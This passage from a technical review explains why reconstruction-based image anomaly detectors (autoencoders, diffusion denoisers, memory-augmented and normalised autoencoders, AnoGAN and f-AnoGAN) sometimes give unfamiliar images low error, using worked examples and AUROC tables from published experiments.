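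Xu and colleagues proved that a very wide ReLU network learns a linear function correctly everywhere, given enough training examples that cover every direction from the origin. Copying the input is a linear function, so the theorem makes it plausible that wide autoencoders trained on varied data learn to copy any image. It doesn't establish this for narrow autoencoders, because the networks it covers have no bottleneck. Photographs also leave out most directions, because raw pixel values are never negative. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, errors outside the training range were much larger when the training data lacked some directions.

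### What sigmoid units change

A sigmoid unit turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If all hidden units are sigmoids, the network's copies can't exceed some maximum length B, because the last layer only adds up a limited number of bounded values. An image of length L greater than B has an error of at least L − B, so the network can't perfectly copy arbitrarily distant images.

In Bouman and Heskes's experiment with a single cloud of points, the low-error area of a sigmoid network ended at about the outermost training points. With two clouds, however, the parts of the network that reconstructed each cloud overlapped in the middle, producing a band of low error between the clouds. A substantial part of this band had lower error than many training points, though no part had lower error than all of them.

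Boundedness seems to explain the difference between ReLU and sigmoid units better than smoothness does. Bouman and Heskes attribute the difference to smoothness, because ReLU has a kink at zero and the sigmoid has none. But the GELU, a popular variant of the ReLU, is smooth and still grows without limit. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports a measurement in which the output of a GELU network grew without limit on both sides, even though a single GELU unit flattens out on one side.

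Behaviour at extreme distances matters less for photographs than these results might suggest. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the greatest possible distance between two CIFAR-sized images, from all black to all white, is √3,072, or about 55. Hein and colleagues point out that, because of this limit, their theorem about distant inputs doesn't directly apply to images. Image autoencoders also commonly have a sigmoid at the output, which keeps the copies in the same range. It is more important to know which images within this range the model can copy, including those that lie between familiar groups.

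### Between the normal groups

Suppose that images have three pixel values and that normal data come in two groups, one on the x-axis and one on the y-axis. A linear autoencoder that copies both groups exactly must also copy their sums:

copy of (3,3,0) = copy of (3,0,0) + copy of (0,3,0) = (3,3,0)

It therefore copies the entire plane that contains the two axes. The points (3,3,0) and (0,0,3) are both 3 units from the nearest normal point, but the first has an error of zero because it lies in the plane. A model that keeps only the plane turns the second into (0,0,0), so its error reflects its full distance from the normal data. Detection therefore depends on the direction in which an anomaly departs from the normal data.

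Yamaç and colleagues call the normal groups taken together the union, and the smallest flat space that contains them the join. Here the union is the two axes and the join is the plane. They prove that if a linear autoencoder can output every point in the union, it can also output every point in the join. Anomalies inside the join therefore get errors as low as those of normal data, a failure they call "join blindness". In the extreme case where all anomalies lie in the join and the model reconstructs it perfectly, every score is zero and the AUROC is 0.5.

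The same effect occurs in a double exposure, the pixel-by-pixel average of two photographs, such as one of a horse and one of a truck. In a linear autoencoder, the double exposure's error at each pixel is the average of the two originals' errors, which partly cancel where they have opposite signs. If the errors are unrelated, the MSE of the double exposure is half the average MSE of the originals. The detector would therefore score these unfamiliar images as more normal than ordinary photographs of horses and trucks.

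A nonlinear network can avoid this. In the example with the axes, it could keep whichever of the first two numbers is larger in absolute value and set the rest to zero. It would reproduce points on either axis exactly and turn (3,2,0) into (3,0,0), an error of 2 units. Yamaç and colleagues prove that no set of possible outputs that includes all normal data can be further from an anomaly than the union is, because enlarging a set can't move its nearest member further away.

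Ordinary training, however, doesn't favour the better network, because the training error depends only on how well the network copies normal data. A network that also copies (3,3,0) does just as well as one that doesn't. Yamaç and colleagues therefore only predict that spare capacity may lead to join blindness in nonlinear networks, and their proof covers only the linear case. To apply the idea to curved sets of images, they replace each curved surface near a given point with a flat one that touches it there.

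Even a network that can output a close match to an unfamiliar image may not do so, because only an ideal network always outputs the nearest image it can produce. For example, a decoder might be able to produce a particular snake, but the encoder might assign that snake the code of a frog. A large range of outputs therefore makes low errors on unfamiliar images possible in a nonlinear network but doesn't guarantee them. Bouman and Heskes did find unfamiliar images with low errors for autoencoders trained on handwritten digits.

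### Losing valid normal detail

If the bottleneck is narrowed too far in an attempt to fix this, the model may keep only the directions that the normal groups share. Yamaç and colleagues call these directions the "meet" of the groups and call the failure "meet preference".

They derive a condition for this in linear autoencoders. Suppose that there are M equally common groups with the same mean. All of them vary in some shared direction, such as overall brightness, and each also varies in a direction of its own, at right angles to all the others. In the combined data the shared direction keeps its full variance, but each group's own direction is active in only one image out of M, so its variance shrinks by a factor of M. A narrow autoencoder keeps the shared direction first if

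shared variance > own variance / M

In an example with ten groups of familiar images, brightness has a variance of 1 in every group, and each group also has a variance of 4 along a direction of its own. In the combined data, brightness still has a variance of 1, but each group's own direction has a variance of only 0.4, because only a tenth of the images vary along it. An autoencoder with a one-number code therefore keeps only brightness, although brightness accounts for just a fifth of the variance within each group. Familiar images have an average squared error of 4. A blank picture that differs from the mean only in brightness has an error of zero, so the detector scores it as more normal than almost every familiar image. With three groups, each group's own direction would have a variance of 1.33 in the combined data, and the autoencoder would keep one of those directions instead of brightness.

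The result concerns the loss of detail in normal images. It doesn't determine the AUROC, which also depends on the reconstruction errors of the anomalies. If those errors are even larger than the errors of the normal images, the detector may still rank the anomalies correctly.

### When unfamiliar images are easier to denoise

A diffusion denoiser doesn't need a narrow code, because the noise the detector adds already removes information. In *DUO*, Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) derived the conditions under which unfamiliar images have lower average error than familiar ones.

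The analysis uses the best possible denoiser, meaning the one with the lowest expected squared error. A noisy image is αx + βε, where x is the clean image, ε is random noise, and α and β are the weights of signal and noise. Many clean images could have produced the same noisy image, so the best denoiser outputs their average, weighting each by its probability given the noisy image. Let D_ID be the best denoiser for familiar data and D_OOD the best one for unfamiliar data. The detector has only D_ID, but the proof also uses D_OOD.

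Even the best denoiser makes errors, since the noise has destroyed some information. Its average error on its own kind of data measures how difficult those data are to denoise. For familiar images, this is also the detector's average score. For an unfamiliar image, Javid and colleagues split the error into two parts:

x − D_ID = (x − D_OOD) + (D_OOD − D_ID)

Squaring this gives the squares of the two parts plus a cross term. The cross term averages out to zero because D_OOD is, by definition, the average of all the clean unfamiliar images that could have produced the noisy one. The remaining terms are the difficulty of the unfamiliar data and the average squared difference between the two denoisers' outputs, or mismatch. Subtracting the familiar images' average error gives their Proposition 1:

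OOD error − ID error = (OOD difficulty − ID difficulty) + mismatch

Unfamiliar images have a lower average error than familiar ones if the difference in difficulty is negative enough to outweigh the mismatch, which is a square and so can't be negative. This can happen even with a perfectly trained denoiser, so better training may not prevent it.

### A one-pixel example

Suppose that an image is a single number with mean zero. Familiar images have a variance of 1 and unfamiliar ones a variance of 0.25, and α and β are both √0.5. The best denoiser for the familiar data multiplies the noisy number by √0.5, so its output is 0.5x + 0.5ε. The error is then 0.5x − 0.5ε, and its average square is

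0.25 × (variance of x) + 0.25

This gives 0.5 for familiar images and 0.3125 for unfamiliar ones, a gap of −0.1875.

We can compute the two parts of the gap separately. The best denoiser for the unfamiliar data outputs 0.2x + 0.2ε, with an average squared error of 0.2, so the difference in difficulty is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. The two denoisers' outputs differ by 0.3x + 0.3ε, which has an average square of 0.09 × (0.25 + 1) = 0.1125. The gap is the sum of the two parts, −0.3 + 0.1125 = −0.1875, as before. If the detector averages each image's score over many draws of noise, its AUROC is about 0.30.

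Javid and colleagues extend the example to any number of pixels. When familiar and unfamiliar data have bell-shaped distributions with the same mean, the gap is negative whenever the unfamiliar data vary less in some directions and no more in any other. Reducing the contrast of images lowers their variation in this way. If the unfamiliar data have the same amounts of variation but in rotated directions, the gap is zero or positive.

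With very strong noise, the result no longer depends on the shape of the distributions. The noisy image contains almost no information, so the denoiser outputs the average familiar image every time. The gap then approaches

(total OOD variance) − (total ID variance) + (squared distance between the two means)

At this extreme, the score measures only how far an image is from the average familiar photograph, so a low-contrast image with ordinary colours gets a low error.

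### The check on trained denoisers

Trained networks only approximate the best denoiser, so Javid and colleagues checked whether the decomposition also holds for them. They tested denoisers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with SVHN's house numbers as the unfamiliar images. They used a third denoiser, trained on SVHN, in place of D_OOD.

This denoiser had a lower error on house numbers than the CIFAR denoisers had on their own photographs, so the difference in difficulty was negative. The mismatch offset only 18% to 51% of this difference, depending on the dataset and the amount of noise, so even the CIFAR denoisers had lower errors on house numbers than on the familiar photographs. The two estimated parts added up to within 8.3% of the measured gap, and within 1.3% when the noise was weak.

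This is good evidence that easier denoising explains the reversal on these two pairs. We can infer little from it about how often reversals occur, because Javid and colleagues picked the pairs on which MSE reversed the order most strongly in their benchmark. House numbers also look different overall from CIFAR photographs, so the check doesn't cover new classes that resemble the familiar ones.

### Denoising a point between two groups

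Unfamiliar data can also have lower errors without having lower contrast in the usual sense. Suppose familiar images are either −1 or +1, with equal probability, and the unfamiliar image is 0. If the noise is too strong for the denoiser to tell −1 from +1, it outputs roughly their average, 0. The unfamiliar image then has a squared error near 0, and the familiar ones have errors near 1. With weak noise, the denoiser outputs whichever of −1 and +1 is closer, so the familiar images have errors near 0 and the unfamiliar one has an error near 1.

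Javid and colleagues prove a general version for familiar data on two parallel flat sheets and unfamiliar data halfway between them. The unfamiliar data have lower average error than the familiar data when the ratio of the sheets' separation to the noise is below one threshold, and higher average error when it is above a second, higher threshold. The low error resembles join blindness, since the model reproduces something between the groups that belongs to neither. Because the effect depends on the amount of noise, a detector may rank the same images correctly at one noise level and wrongly at another. Uncertainty about which group an image came from still affects how strongly the denoiser responds to small changes in its input, and Javid and colleagues use this response as a second score.

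They also simulated four groups of familiar data in 16 dimensions, with the unfamiliar data in a compact cloud at their centre. The formula for the best denoiser is known here, so imperfect training did not affect the results. Letting each group vary in more directions made the familiar data harder to denoise and left the unfamiliar data unchanged, so the AUROC fell from about 0.61 to 0.30.

### How often do natural images fall there?

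The linear proofs show that some unfamiliar images have zero reconstruction error, and Proposition 1 shows when unfamiliar images have lower average error than familiar ones. Neither result establishes how often a photograph of a new class will have low error.

A linear autoencoder can exactly copy only a very small part of the set of all possible images. With 128 directions out of 3,072, it captures on average only about 4% of the variation in random static and leaves 96% as error. The proofs still matter in practice because photographs share many broad patterns, and the 128 directions capture mostly those patterns. The proofs would hardly matter if unfamiliar images were spread evenly over all possible directions.

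A linear autoencoder's average squared error on a new class depends only on the class's variance outside the learned subspace and the distance of its mean from that subspace. If photographs of snakes had the same average image as the familiar photographs, and the same variances and correlations between pixels, their average error would be the same. These statistics contain no direct information about what the images depict, but real classes may still differ in them, and the proofs don't show by how much.

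An average can also mislead about how a detector ranks individual images. Suppose four familiar images have errors of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, which average 0.3, and every unfamiliar image has an error of 0.2. The average gap is negative, as in a reversal, but the unfamiliar images score higher than three of the four familiar ones, so the AUROC is 0.75.

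## Experiments that vary one part of an autoencoder

Small autoencoders trained on handwritten digits are useful for finding unfamiliar real images with low reconstruction errors, because researchers can retrain the networks with a wider code, an extra module or a different training objective and see which images go undetected. Most of the experiments below use MNIST, whose images each have 784 values (28 × 28 pixels).

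### A network trained only on zeros

In 2018, Denouden and colleagues trained an autoencoder with a 16-number code on images of the digit 0. Its AUROC for detecting the other nine digits was 0.979, but some digits that were obviously not zeros to a human eye each had a lower error than at least 48% of the test zeros. A threshold low enough to flag any of these digits would also flag at least 48% of the zeros. The AUROC can be high despite such cases because it averages over all pairs of a zero and another digit.

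They repeated the experiment for every digit and ten code sizes. The AUROC of reconstruction error for three of the digits was:

| Numbers in the code | Trained on 0 | Trained on 1 | Trained on 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.948 | 0.998 | 0.872 |
| 4 | 0.983 | 0.999 | 0.900 |
| 8 | 0.989 | 0.999 | 0.810 |
| 64 | 0.944 | 0.998 | 0.696 |
| 512 | 0.848 | 0.998 | 0.691 |

Widening the code made detection much worse when the familiar digit was 2, but not when it was 1. This is probably because 1 is the simplest digit, so almost any other digit has more ink for the network to reconstruct wrongly. A network trained on 2s, however, is tested on some unfamiliar digits that are easier to reconstruct than a 2.

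The bottom row is less informative than it looks because the layers before the code had already reduced the image to two 7 × 7 grids, or 98 numbers. A code of 512 numbers therefore had no more information to store than a code of 98. Random variation between training runs also seems large. For the zeros, the AUROC rose from 0.854 with 128 numbers to 0.954 with 256, and the extra width is unlikely to have caused that improvement.

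### Measuring how unusual the code is

To catch digits with remote codes, like (100,100) in the two-pixel example, Denouden and colleagues used the Mahalanobis distance between the code z of a new image and the average training code μ:

distance = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

The matrix Σ holds the variances and covariances of the training codes. If the code is a single number, the formula reduces to |z − μ| / σ, the number of standard deviations between the code and the average. They added the distance and the reconstruction error after dividing each by its standard deviation on held-out familiar images, so that neither would dominate the sum.

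For the digit 0 with a 16-number code, the combined score raised the AUROC from 0.979 to 0.995. The gain was much larger where reconstruction error had done badly. For example, the AUROC for the digit 2 with a 64-number code rose from 0.696 to 0.937. Even at the code size that suited reconstruction error best, the combined score was still better for eight of the ten digits. It was slightly worse for 1 and much worse for 5, where the AUROC fell from 0.920 to 0.802.

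The distance takes little extra computation, but it treats all the familiar codes as a single cluster. Suppose half of them lie around −3 and half around +3, each half with a standard deviation of 1. The codes together then have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 3.2. An image with a code of 0 belongs to neither half, yet its distance is zero, while typical familiar images have a distance of about 0.95. Denouden and colleagues trained on one digit at a time and left the case of several familiar classes to future work.

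### Decoded images that are not digits

Bouman and Heskes found an image of this in-between kind in 2025. They gave a convolutional autoencoder a code of only two numbers so that they could survey its latent space on a grid. They decoded each grid point into an image, passed that image through the autoencoder and recorded the reconstruction error.

With 0 and 1 as the familiar digits, they found a very small area of low error where the two groups of codes meet. An image decoded from it mixed features of a 0 and a 1. Its error was 0.022, while the best-copied training image had an error of 1.61. With 4, 5 and 7 as the familiar digits, they found another low-error area, this time outside the familiar codes. An image from there shared some features with the training digits but didn't look like any of them, and its error was 0.014 against a training minimum of 8.47. (Pixel values run from 0 to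 1, so an average squared error can't exceed 1, and these figures are presumably sums over the 784 pixels.)

The factor of 600 between 8.47 and 0.014 makes the failure look worse than it is. The decoder had produced the non-digit, so it was able to draw it, and the error was low because the encoder happened to assign the image nearly the same code again. A real 4 has quirks of handwriting that a two-number code can't record, so a decoded 4 would probably also have had a far lower error than any real one. The experiment shows that the detector would accept an image that is not a digit, but it doesn't measure how often the detector would fail on images that people draw.

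One low-error area, at the edge of the 1s, was not a problem because it produced 1s written at an unusual slant, which a detector ought to accept. The effect also depended on the choice of digits and on the random seed that set the network's starting weights. In some runs the areas disappeared after one pass through the training data and came back after the next. Errors on familiar images don't show whether a given network has such an area, so Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for one before relying on the detector, using a grid for small codes and gradient-based optimisation for larger ones.

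### The dispute over the bottleneck

An autoencoder that learns the identity function returns every input unchanged, so its reconstruction error is useless for detection. Researchers disagree about how much of the method's failure this explains.

*A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (You, Cui and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known account of the problem, which it calls the "identical shortcut". The experiments used MVTec-AD, a set of photographs of 15 kinds of factory products and materials, some with defects. The networks reconstructed features from a pretrained image classifier instead of pixels. As training on all 15 categories went on, the reconstruction error on normal items became extremely small, but the AUROC peaked and then fell sharply. By then the networks were reproducing the defects too. The paper points out that a single layer computing xW + b can reach zero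 error by making W the identity matrix and b zero, which requires no knowledge of what a normal item looks like.

When they trained one of these networks, a plain multilayer network, separately for each category, its AUROC kept rising as the error fell. They concluded that varied training data make a network more likely to learn the shortcut, since copying everything is easier than learning 15 kinds of object. The 2024 paper *Toward Multi-class Anomaly Detection* attributes the shortcut more to the model, having found it in a toy experiment with a plain autoencoder even when the normal data formed a single class.

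The remedy proposed by You and colleagues also tests their explanation. They used a transformer, whose attention layers assemble the output using learned "query" vectors that reflect normal items. Adding one set of queries raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.876. It reached 0.965 after they added queries to every decoder layer, stopped each location from attending to itself and its neighbours, and trained the network to repair noisy features. Making direct copying harder therefore greatly improved the detection of factory defects. However, a defect is usually a local flaw in a familiar object, so the result is weak evidence about detecting a new kind of object.

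Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024), in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, replied that a small enough code rules out the shortcut. They consider a bottleneck with linear layers that take D features down to d numbers and back up to D. For the output to always equal the input, the product of the two weight matrices must be the D × D identity matrix. That gives D² equations for 2Dd unknown weights, and they argue that no solution exists when d is less than D/2. In fact, the identity is impossible whenever d is less than D, because anything that passes linearly through d numbers can vary in at most d independent directions.

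But their own experiments show that ruling out the identity doesn't settle the matter. They set D to 1,024 and trained on normal medical scans with codes of 1 to 128 numbers, all far below the limit. The AUROC still depended heavily on the width:

| Numbers in the code | Chest X-rays (RSNA) | Chest X-rays (VinDr-CXR) | Brain MRI (Brain Tumor) | Brain MRI (BraTS2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.605 | 0.486 | 0.865 | 0.805 |
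| 32 | 0.628 | 0.525 | 0.871 | 0.821 |
| 16 | 0.675 | 0.564 | 0.859 | 0.826 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.613 | 0.708 | 0.794 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.594 | 0.366 | 0.728 |

Cai and colleagues acknowledge that networks that avoid the shortcut still reproduce some abnormal regions. They propose that the code should carry exactly as much information as the normal images contain. The best code widths fit this idea, since healthy brain MRI slices vary more than healthy chest X-rays and needed wider codes. However, they acknowledge as a limitation that they found these widths by testing on known anomalies, which engineers usually don't have. Limiting how much information the code carries also doesn't determine what that information describes, so a code just large enough for a familiar image may also be large enough for an unfamiliar one of similar complexity.

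Bouman and Heskes offered their two-number codes as proof that the failure doesn't require the identity shortcut. Two numbers can't record 784 arbitrary pixel values, yet the network copied some non-digits almost perfectly. The failure also occurs with images that weren't constructed with a decoder. *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* (Yoon, Noh and Park, 2021) describes an autoencoder trained on MNIST that reproduced blank images, fragments of digits and characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten alphabets. It failed to reproduce a shirt, so it hadn't learned the identity function, which copies every input.

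The claims are compatible because a small code prevents an autoencoder from copying every image, but the autoencoder can still copy some unfamiliar ones. The shortcut nevertheless still appears in the literature, and *Statistical Non-linear Reconstruction Loss for Image Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes it as a fundamental challenge.

### Taking the bottleneck away

If the bottleneck were what kept an autoencoder from copying everything, removing it should ruin detection. Yong and Brintrup (2022), in *Do autoencoders need a bottleneck for anomaly detection?*, tried this in two ways. They made the code at least as wide as the image, and they added skip connections, which carry information from encoder layers directly to decoder layers without passing through the code. For ordinary autoencoders, the average AUROC over four runs was:

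| Network | CIFAR against house numbers | Clothing against digits |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower code, no skips | 0.686 | 0.986 |
| Narrower code, skips | 0.816 | 0.912 |
| Wide code, no skips | 0.692 | 0.976 |
| Wide code, skips | 0.820 | 0.858 |

None of these networks behaved like the identity function, which would have scored 0.5. Yong and Brintrup suggest that nonlinear layers and ordinary features of training, such as small batches and the choice of optimiser, keep networks from learning the identity. Without skip connections, widening the code made little difference. Adding skip connections improved results on colour photographs but worsened them on clothing, so these experiments don't support removing the bottleneck in general.

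The "narrower" codes were not very narrow, with a tenth or half as many values as the input. For CIFAR that means at least 307 values, while Bouman and Heskes used two. On the pair of datasets in the first column, a squared-error autoencoder in the 2021 study by Yong, Pearce and Brintrup had an AUROC of only 0.038. None of the four designs from 2022 scored nearly that low, so other details of the network or its training can evidently matter more than the bottleneck.

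### Replacing the code with stored patterns

Another approach keeps the width fixed and restricts which codes can reach the decoder. *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2019) adds a memory between the encoder and the decoder. Training fills it with N codes that represent typical familiar patterns. The network compares a new image's code with every stored code and passes the decoder a weighted average of the stored codes instead of the image's own code.

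The weights come from the cosine similarity between codes, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite directions. The network raises e to the power of each similarity and divides by the sum of the results, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. This barely favours the best match. With 100 stored codes, the number used for MNIST, even a perfect match competing with 99 opposite codes gets only

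e / (e + 99/e) ≈ 0.07

of the total weight. Gong and colleagues realised that a blend of many stored codes could still reproduce an anomaly, so they set every weight below a threshold to zero and rescaled the rest. They recommend a threshold between 1/N and 3/N. At 1/N, or 0.01, the 99 opposite codes drop out, since each has a weight of 0.009, and the decoder receives the matching code alone. A small penalty during training encourages the network to concentrate its weights further.

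This design addresses one of the two geometric failures from the linear examples more directly than the other. A weighted average with positive weights always lies among the stored codes, so the decoder never receives a code far outside them. But an average of a stored 0 and a stored 1 lies between the two groups, and the threshold makes such mixtures less likely but still allows them.

Cai and colleagues compared the memory with plain autoencoders on their medical scans, using the same basic network and a code of 16 numbers:

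| Scans | Plain autoencoder | With memory | Plain, best code size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (RSNA) | 0.675 | 0.696 | 0.729 |
| Chest X-rays (VinDr-CXR) | 0.564 | 0.569 | 0.613 |
| Brain MRI (Brain Tumor) | 0.859 | 0.826 | 0.871 |
| Brain MRI (BraTS2021) | 0.826 | 0.639 | 0.826 |

The memory helped slightly with X-rays, but simply narrowing the code helped more. The memory made results worse on both sets of MRI scans, as one would expect if it also discards normal detail. Bouman and Heskes also object that the memory greatly weakens reconstruction and complicates training. The results in the last column are too favorable to the plain autoencoder, because Cai and colleagues chose its code size using the test results.

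A memory could in principle help detect new classes, because the decoder has to reconstruct a snake from patterns found in familiar photographs. But the stored codes can represent not just whole images but also edges and other parts that snakes share with familiar animals. In a comparison by Yamaç and colleagues, the memory's average AUROC on CIFAR-10's one-class tests was only 0.585.

### Raising the error of other images

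Yoon and colleagues changed the training objective so that it also depends on the errors of unfamiliar images. Their normalised autoencoder turns reconstruction error into a probability density:

p(x) = exp(−error(x) / T) / Ω

Here T is a constant, and Ω is the sum of exp(−error / T) over all possible images. Dividing by Ω makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training maximises the probability of the familiar images. A low error on any other image increases Ω and so reduces that probability.

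For example, suppose T is 1 and there are only three images. A familiar horse and an unfamiliar snake each have an error of 1, and an image of static has an error of 5. The horse's probability is then 0.50. If training raises the snake's error to 5, the horse's probability rises to 0.96, even though the network copies the horse no better. This change would not lower an ordinary autoencoder's training loss, which is the horse's error alone.

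Summing exp(−error / T) over all possible images is infeasible, so the method estimates the effect by sampling. It starts from an image and repeatedly takes small steps towards lower error, adding a little random noise each time. This leads to images that the network copies well. Training then raises the error on these images and lowers it on the familiar ones. If the sampling reaches an image of a snake that the network can copy, the network gradually loses that ability.

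The starting point for sampling matters a lot, because chains that begin at the training images and run for only a few steps may never reach a distant area of low error. Yoon and colleagues therefore start from images that the decoder can produce. Bouman and Heskes later used a similar idea to find their non-digits, but they used it to check a finished network rather than to train one. The normalised network was much less prone to reproduce unfamiliar images than another network with the same architecture, also trained on MNIST. Normalised training requires a fresh round of sampling at every step, though the finished detector needs none.

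Training can also become unstable. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (CMS Collaboration, 2025), a paper on particle collisions at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, explains why. The original method minimises the average error of the familiar data minus that of the samples, so training has to lower one error while raising the other, and these goals conflict. The difference can also be zero while the samples are still far from the data. If the familiar images were all horses, the samples were all snakes, and both had an error of 1, the difference would be 1 − 1 = 0.

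The CMS Collaboration instead minimises the Wasserstein distance between the samples and the training data, roughly the least total movement needed to turn one set of points into the other. That distance would be large in the snake example. Working with measurements of particle jets, not photographs, the collaboration reports stable training and good detection of simulated signals that an ordinary autoencoder missed because it reconstructed them accurately.

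The improvement is evidence that unconstrained copying is a cause of failure, but it doesn't show that normalisation enables an autoencoder to detect new content. Glow also assigns normalised probabilities, yet it assigned higher probability to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs. The normalised autoencoder adds a search for images that it copies too well. Training could raise the error on snakes only if that search reached them, or images similar enough to affect them, among the vast number of possible photographs. The objective doesn't distinguish an image with a new subject from one with an unusual arrangement of pixels.

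### Pushing copies away from altered images

Yamaç and colleagues avoid the search by altering familiar images themselves, as they did in their work on blurred photographs. If d is the distance between two images, the loss they add for the copy of an altered image is

d(copy, clean) + max(0, α · d(altered, clean) − d(copy, altered))

When α = 1 and an alteration moves an image 2 units, a network that copies the altered image has a first term of 2 and a second of 2 − 0, for a total of 4. If it restores the clean image, the terms are 0 and 2 − 2, for a total of 0. Without the second term, this is a denoising autoencoder, and the totals would be 2 and 0. Both versions have the same ideal output when α is 1, but adding the second term penalises copying more heavily. A larger α requires the output to be further from the altered image.

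To test the method, Yamaç and colleagues rebuilt Bouman and Heskes's network with 4, 5 and 7 as the familiar digits and used the other seven real digits as anomalies. They then changed it step by step:

| Network | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Two-number code | 0.866 |
| Nine-number code | 0.893 |
| With the push-and-pull loss | 0.897 |
| With a second, nested autoencoder | 0.909 |
| With a sparsity penalty | 0.928 |
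| With masked training images | 0.929 |

The first row shows that a network of the kind that reconstructed the decoded non-digits with low error still ranks real digits correctly in about 87% of pairs. So an autoencoder can have an area of low error in its latent space and still detect fairly well the anomalies that happen to be in the test set.

The wider code accounts for 0.027 of the total gain of 0.063. This fits the prediction that a code can be too small to preserve the differences between familiar groups, and it goes against the simple rule that a tighter bottleneck is safer. On the single network, the push-and-pull loss added 0.004, no more than the variation between the five random seeds. Denoising alone did about as well, with an AUROC of 0.895.

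The larger gains came after Yamaç and colleagues added a second autoencoder that works on the codes of the first. They froze the first network, expanded its nine-number codes to 60 numbers and trained the second network to restore altered codes. The first decoder then turned the second network's output into an image. With ordinary training, the second network added nothing, because it could pass the codes through unchanged. A sparsity penalty alone didn't help either. The improvement to 0.928 required the nested network, the new loss and the penalty together, so one can't credit all of it to pushing copies away from altered images.

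The benefit also depended on which digits were familiar. When 1, 3 and 7 were the anomalies, adding the nested network raised the AUROC from 0.722 to 0.816, but the sparsity penalty then reduced it to 0.782. When 1 was familiar, along with 2, 5, 7 and 8, nesting changed the AUROC only from 0.921 to 0.922. The method also involves training two networks in sequence and choosing the alterations and the number of levels by hand.

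### Eights, ones and nines

Yamaç and colleagues also checked which digits each network caught when the familiar ones were 4, 5 and 7. They measured the difference between the original image and the final output, and separately how much the second autoencoder had changed the code. They set the thresholds so that the two tests together flagged about 5% of familiar images. Averages over 12 runs for three of the unfamiliar digits were:

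| Digit | Flagged by image error | Flagged by change in code | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 87.6% | 12.4% | 11.7% |
| 1 | 12.3% | 57.6% | 39.6% |
| 9 | 10.1% | 4.9% | 87.0% |

The first autoencoder gives an 8 a code close to that of a 5, so the image error is large and the second autoencoder has little to correct in the code. The first autoencoder reconstructs a 1 almost exactly, but the second then moves its code towards those of the familiar digits, so the 1 can be detected from the change in its code.

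After that correction, most of the 1s came out looking like 7s. The network had turned unfamiliar images into familiar ones, as expected under the compression argument. But the image error flagged only about one in eight of the 1s, because a 1 and a 7 share their long stroke and turning one into the other changes few pixels. Suppressing copying therefore didn't fix the score. The change in the code caught many more of the 1s, but Yamaç and colleagues used it only for this analysis, and the AUROC values above come from image error alone.

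Neither measurement was much use for 9s, probably because a 9 can look very similar to a 4 or a 7. The guarantee that Yamaç and colleagues prove for their loss covers only the altered images sampled during training. An alteration that turned a 4 into a 9 would train the network to reject that 9, but nothing in the method makes such an alteration likely. Without labels, the method also cannot detect that a small change in the strokes has produced a different digit.

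## Experiments that fit unfamiliar images with GANs

An autoencoder's decoder learns to copy its input, so it sometimes copies a digit that was absent from training. A GAN's generator trains only against the discriminator, the network that distinguishes generated images from real ones, so a successful generator should output only familiar-looking images. *A Survey on GANs for Anomaly Detection* (2019) explains that this made GANs attractive as detectors because the reconstruction of an anomalous image should look normal, and its difference from the original should then reveal the anomaly.

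However, training shapes the generator's output only for codes drawn from the distribution used in training. A detector searching for the best match can move to other codes, where the output need not resemble the training images.

### AnoGAN's search

The first GAN-based detector, AnoGAN, came from Schlegl, Seeböck and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Generative Adversarial Networks to Guide Marker Discovery*. They trained a GAN on a million small patches, 64 × 64 pixels each, from retinal scans of 270 healthy eyes. To score a new patch x, AnoGAN goes through these steps:

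1. Draw a random code z and generate the image G(z).
2. Add up the pixel differences, R = Σ|x − G(z)|.
3. Pass both images through the discriminator, take the responses f of an intermediate layer and add up their differences, D = Σ|f(x) − f(G(z))|.
4. Combine the two sums into a loss, 0.9R + 0.1D.
5. Change z slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, leaving both networks fixed.
6. Repeat 500 times and use the final loss as the anomaly score.

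AnoGAN's discriminator term measures a second distance between the patch and its copy, not whether the patch looks healthy. AnoGAN can therefore detect an anomaly only if the search fails to copy it.

On these scans, the search often failed. Schlegl and colleagues tested 8,192 patches and counted a patch as anomalous if even one pixel showed retinal fluid. AnoGAN reached an AUROC of 0.89, while an adversarially trained autoencoder of similar depth, with the same kind of score, reached 0.73. Schlegl and colleagues observed that the autoencoder tended to adapt too closely to anomalous images. This is fair evidence that a GAN can be safer than an autoencoder. But retinal fluid visibly changes a patch's brightness and texture, and AnoGAN did much worse on CIFAR-10's one-class tests, where the anomalies are new kinds of object.

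### f-AnoGAN's encoder

Running 500 search steps for every image is slow, so Schlegl, Seeböck and colleagues (2019) replaced the search with a trained encoder in *f-AnoGAN*. They trained a GAN on healthy images, froze it, and then trained the encoder to find codes from which the generator could rebuild healthy images. Finding the code for a new image takes only one pass through the encoder. The score still combines pixel differences with differences in discriminator features.

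The result is an autoencoder whose decoder was never trained to reconstruct images. Its error may be high because the generator can't produce the image or because the encoder picked a poor code. *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* (2025) makes a similar distinction for decoders generally. An encoder is enough to invert a decoder on images from the training domain. For other images, the paper either runs a gradient search starting from the encoder's code or trains the encoder further on out-of-domain images that the decoder generates. So f-AnoGAN may flag an unfamiliar image that a longer search would have reconstructed. This helps detection, but the high error is weak evidence that the generator can't produce the image.

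The encoder can also cause poor reconstructions of familiar images. In *Unsupervised anomaly detection using Bayesian flow networks* (2025), a study of brain scans, f-AnoGAN reconstructed healthy brains poorly and was one of the two weakest detectors. The other, a diffusion method, reconstructed healthy scans well but also reproduced a substantial part of the anomaly.

### A face generator that draws cats and cars

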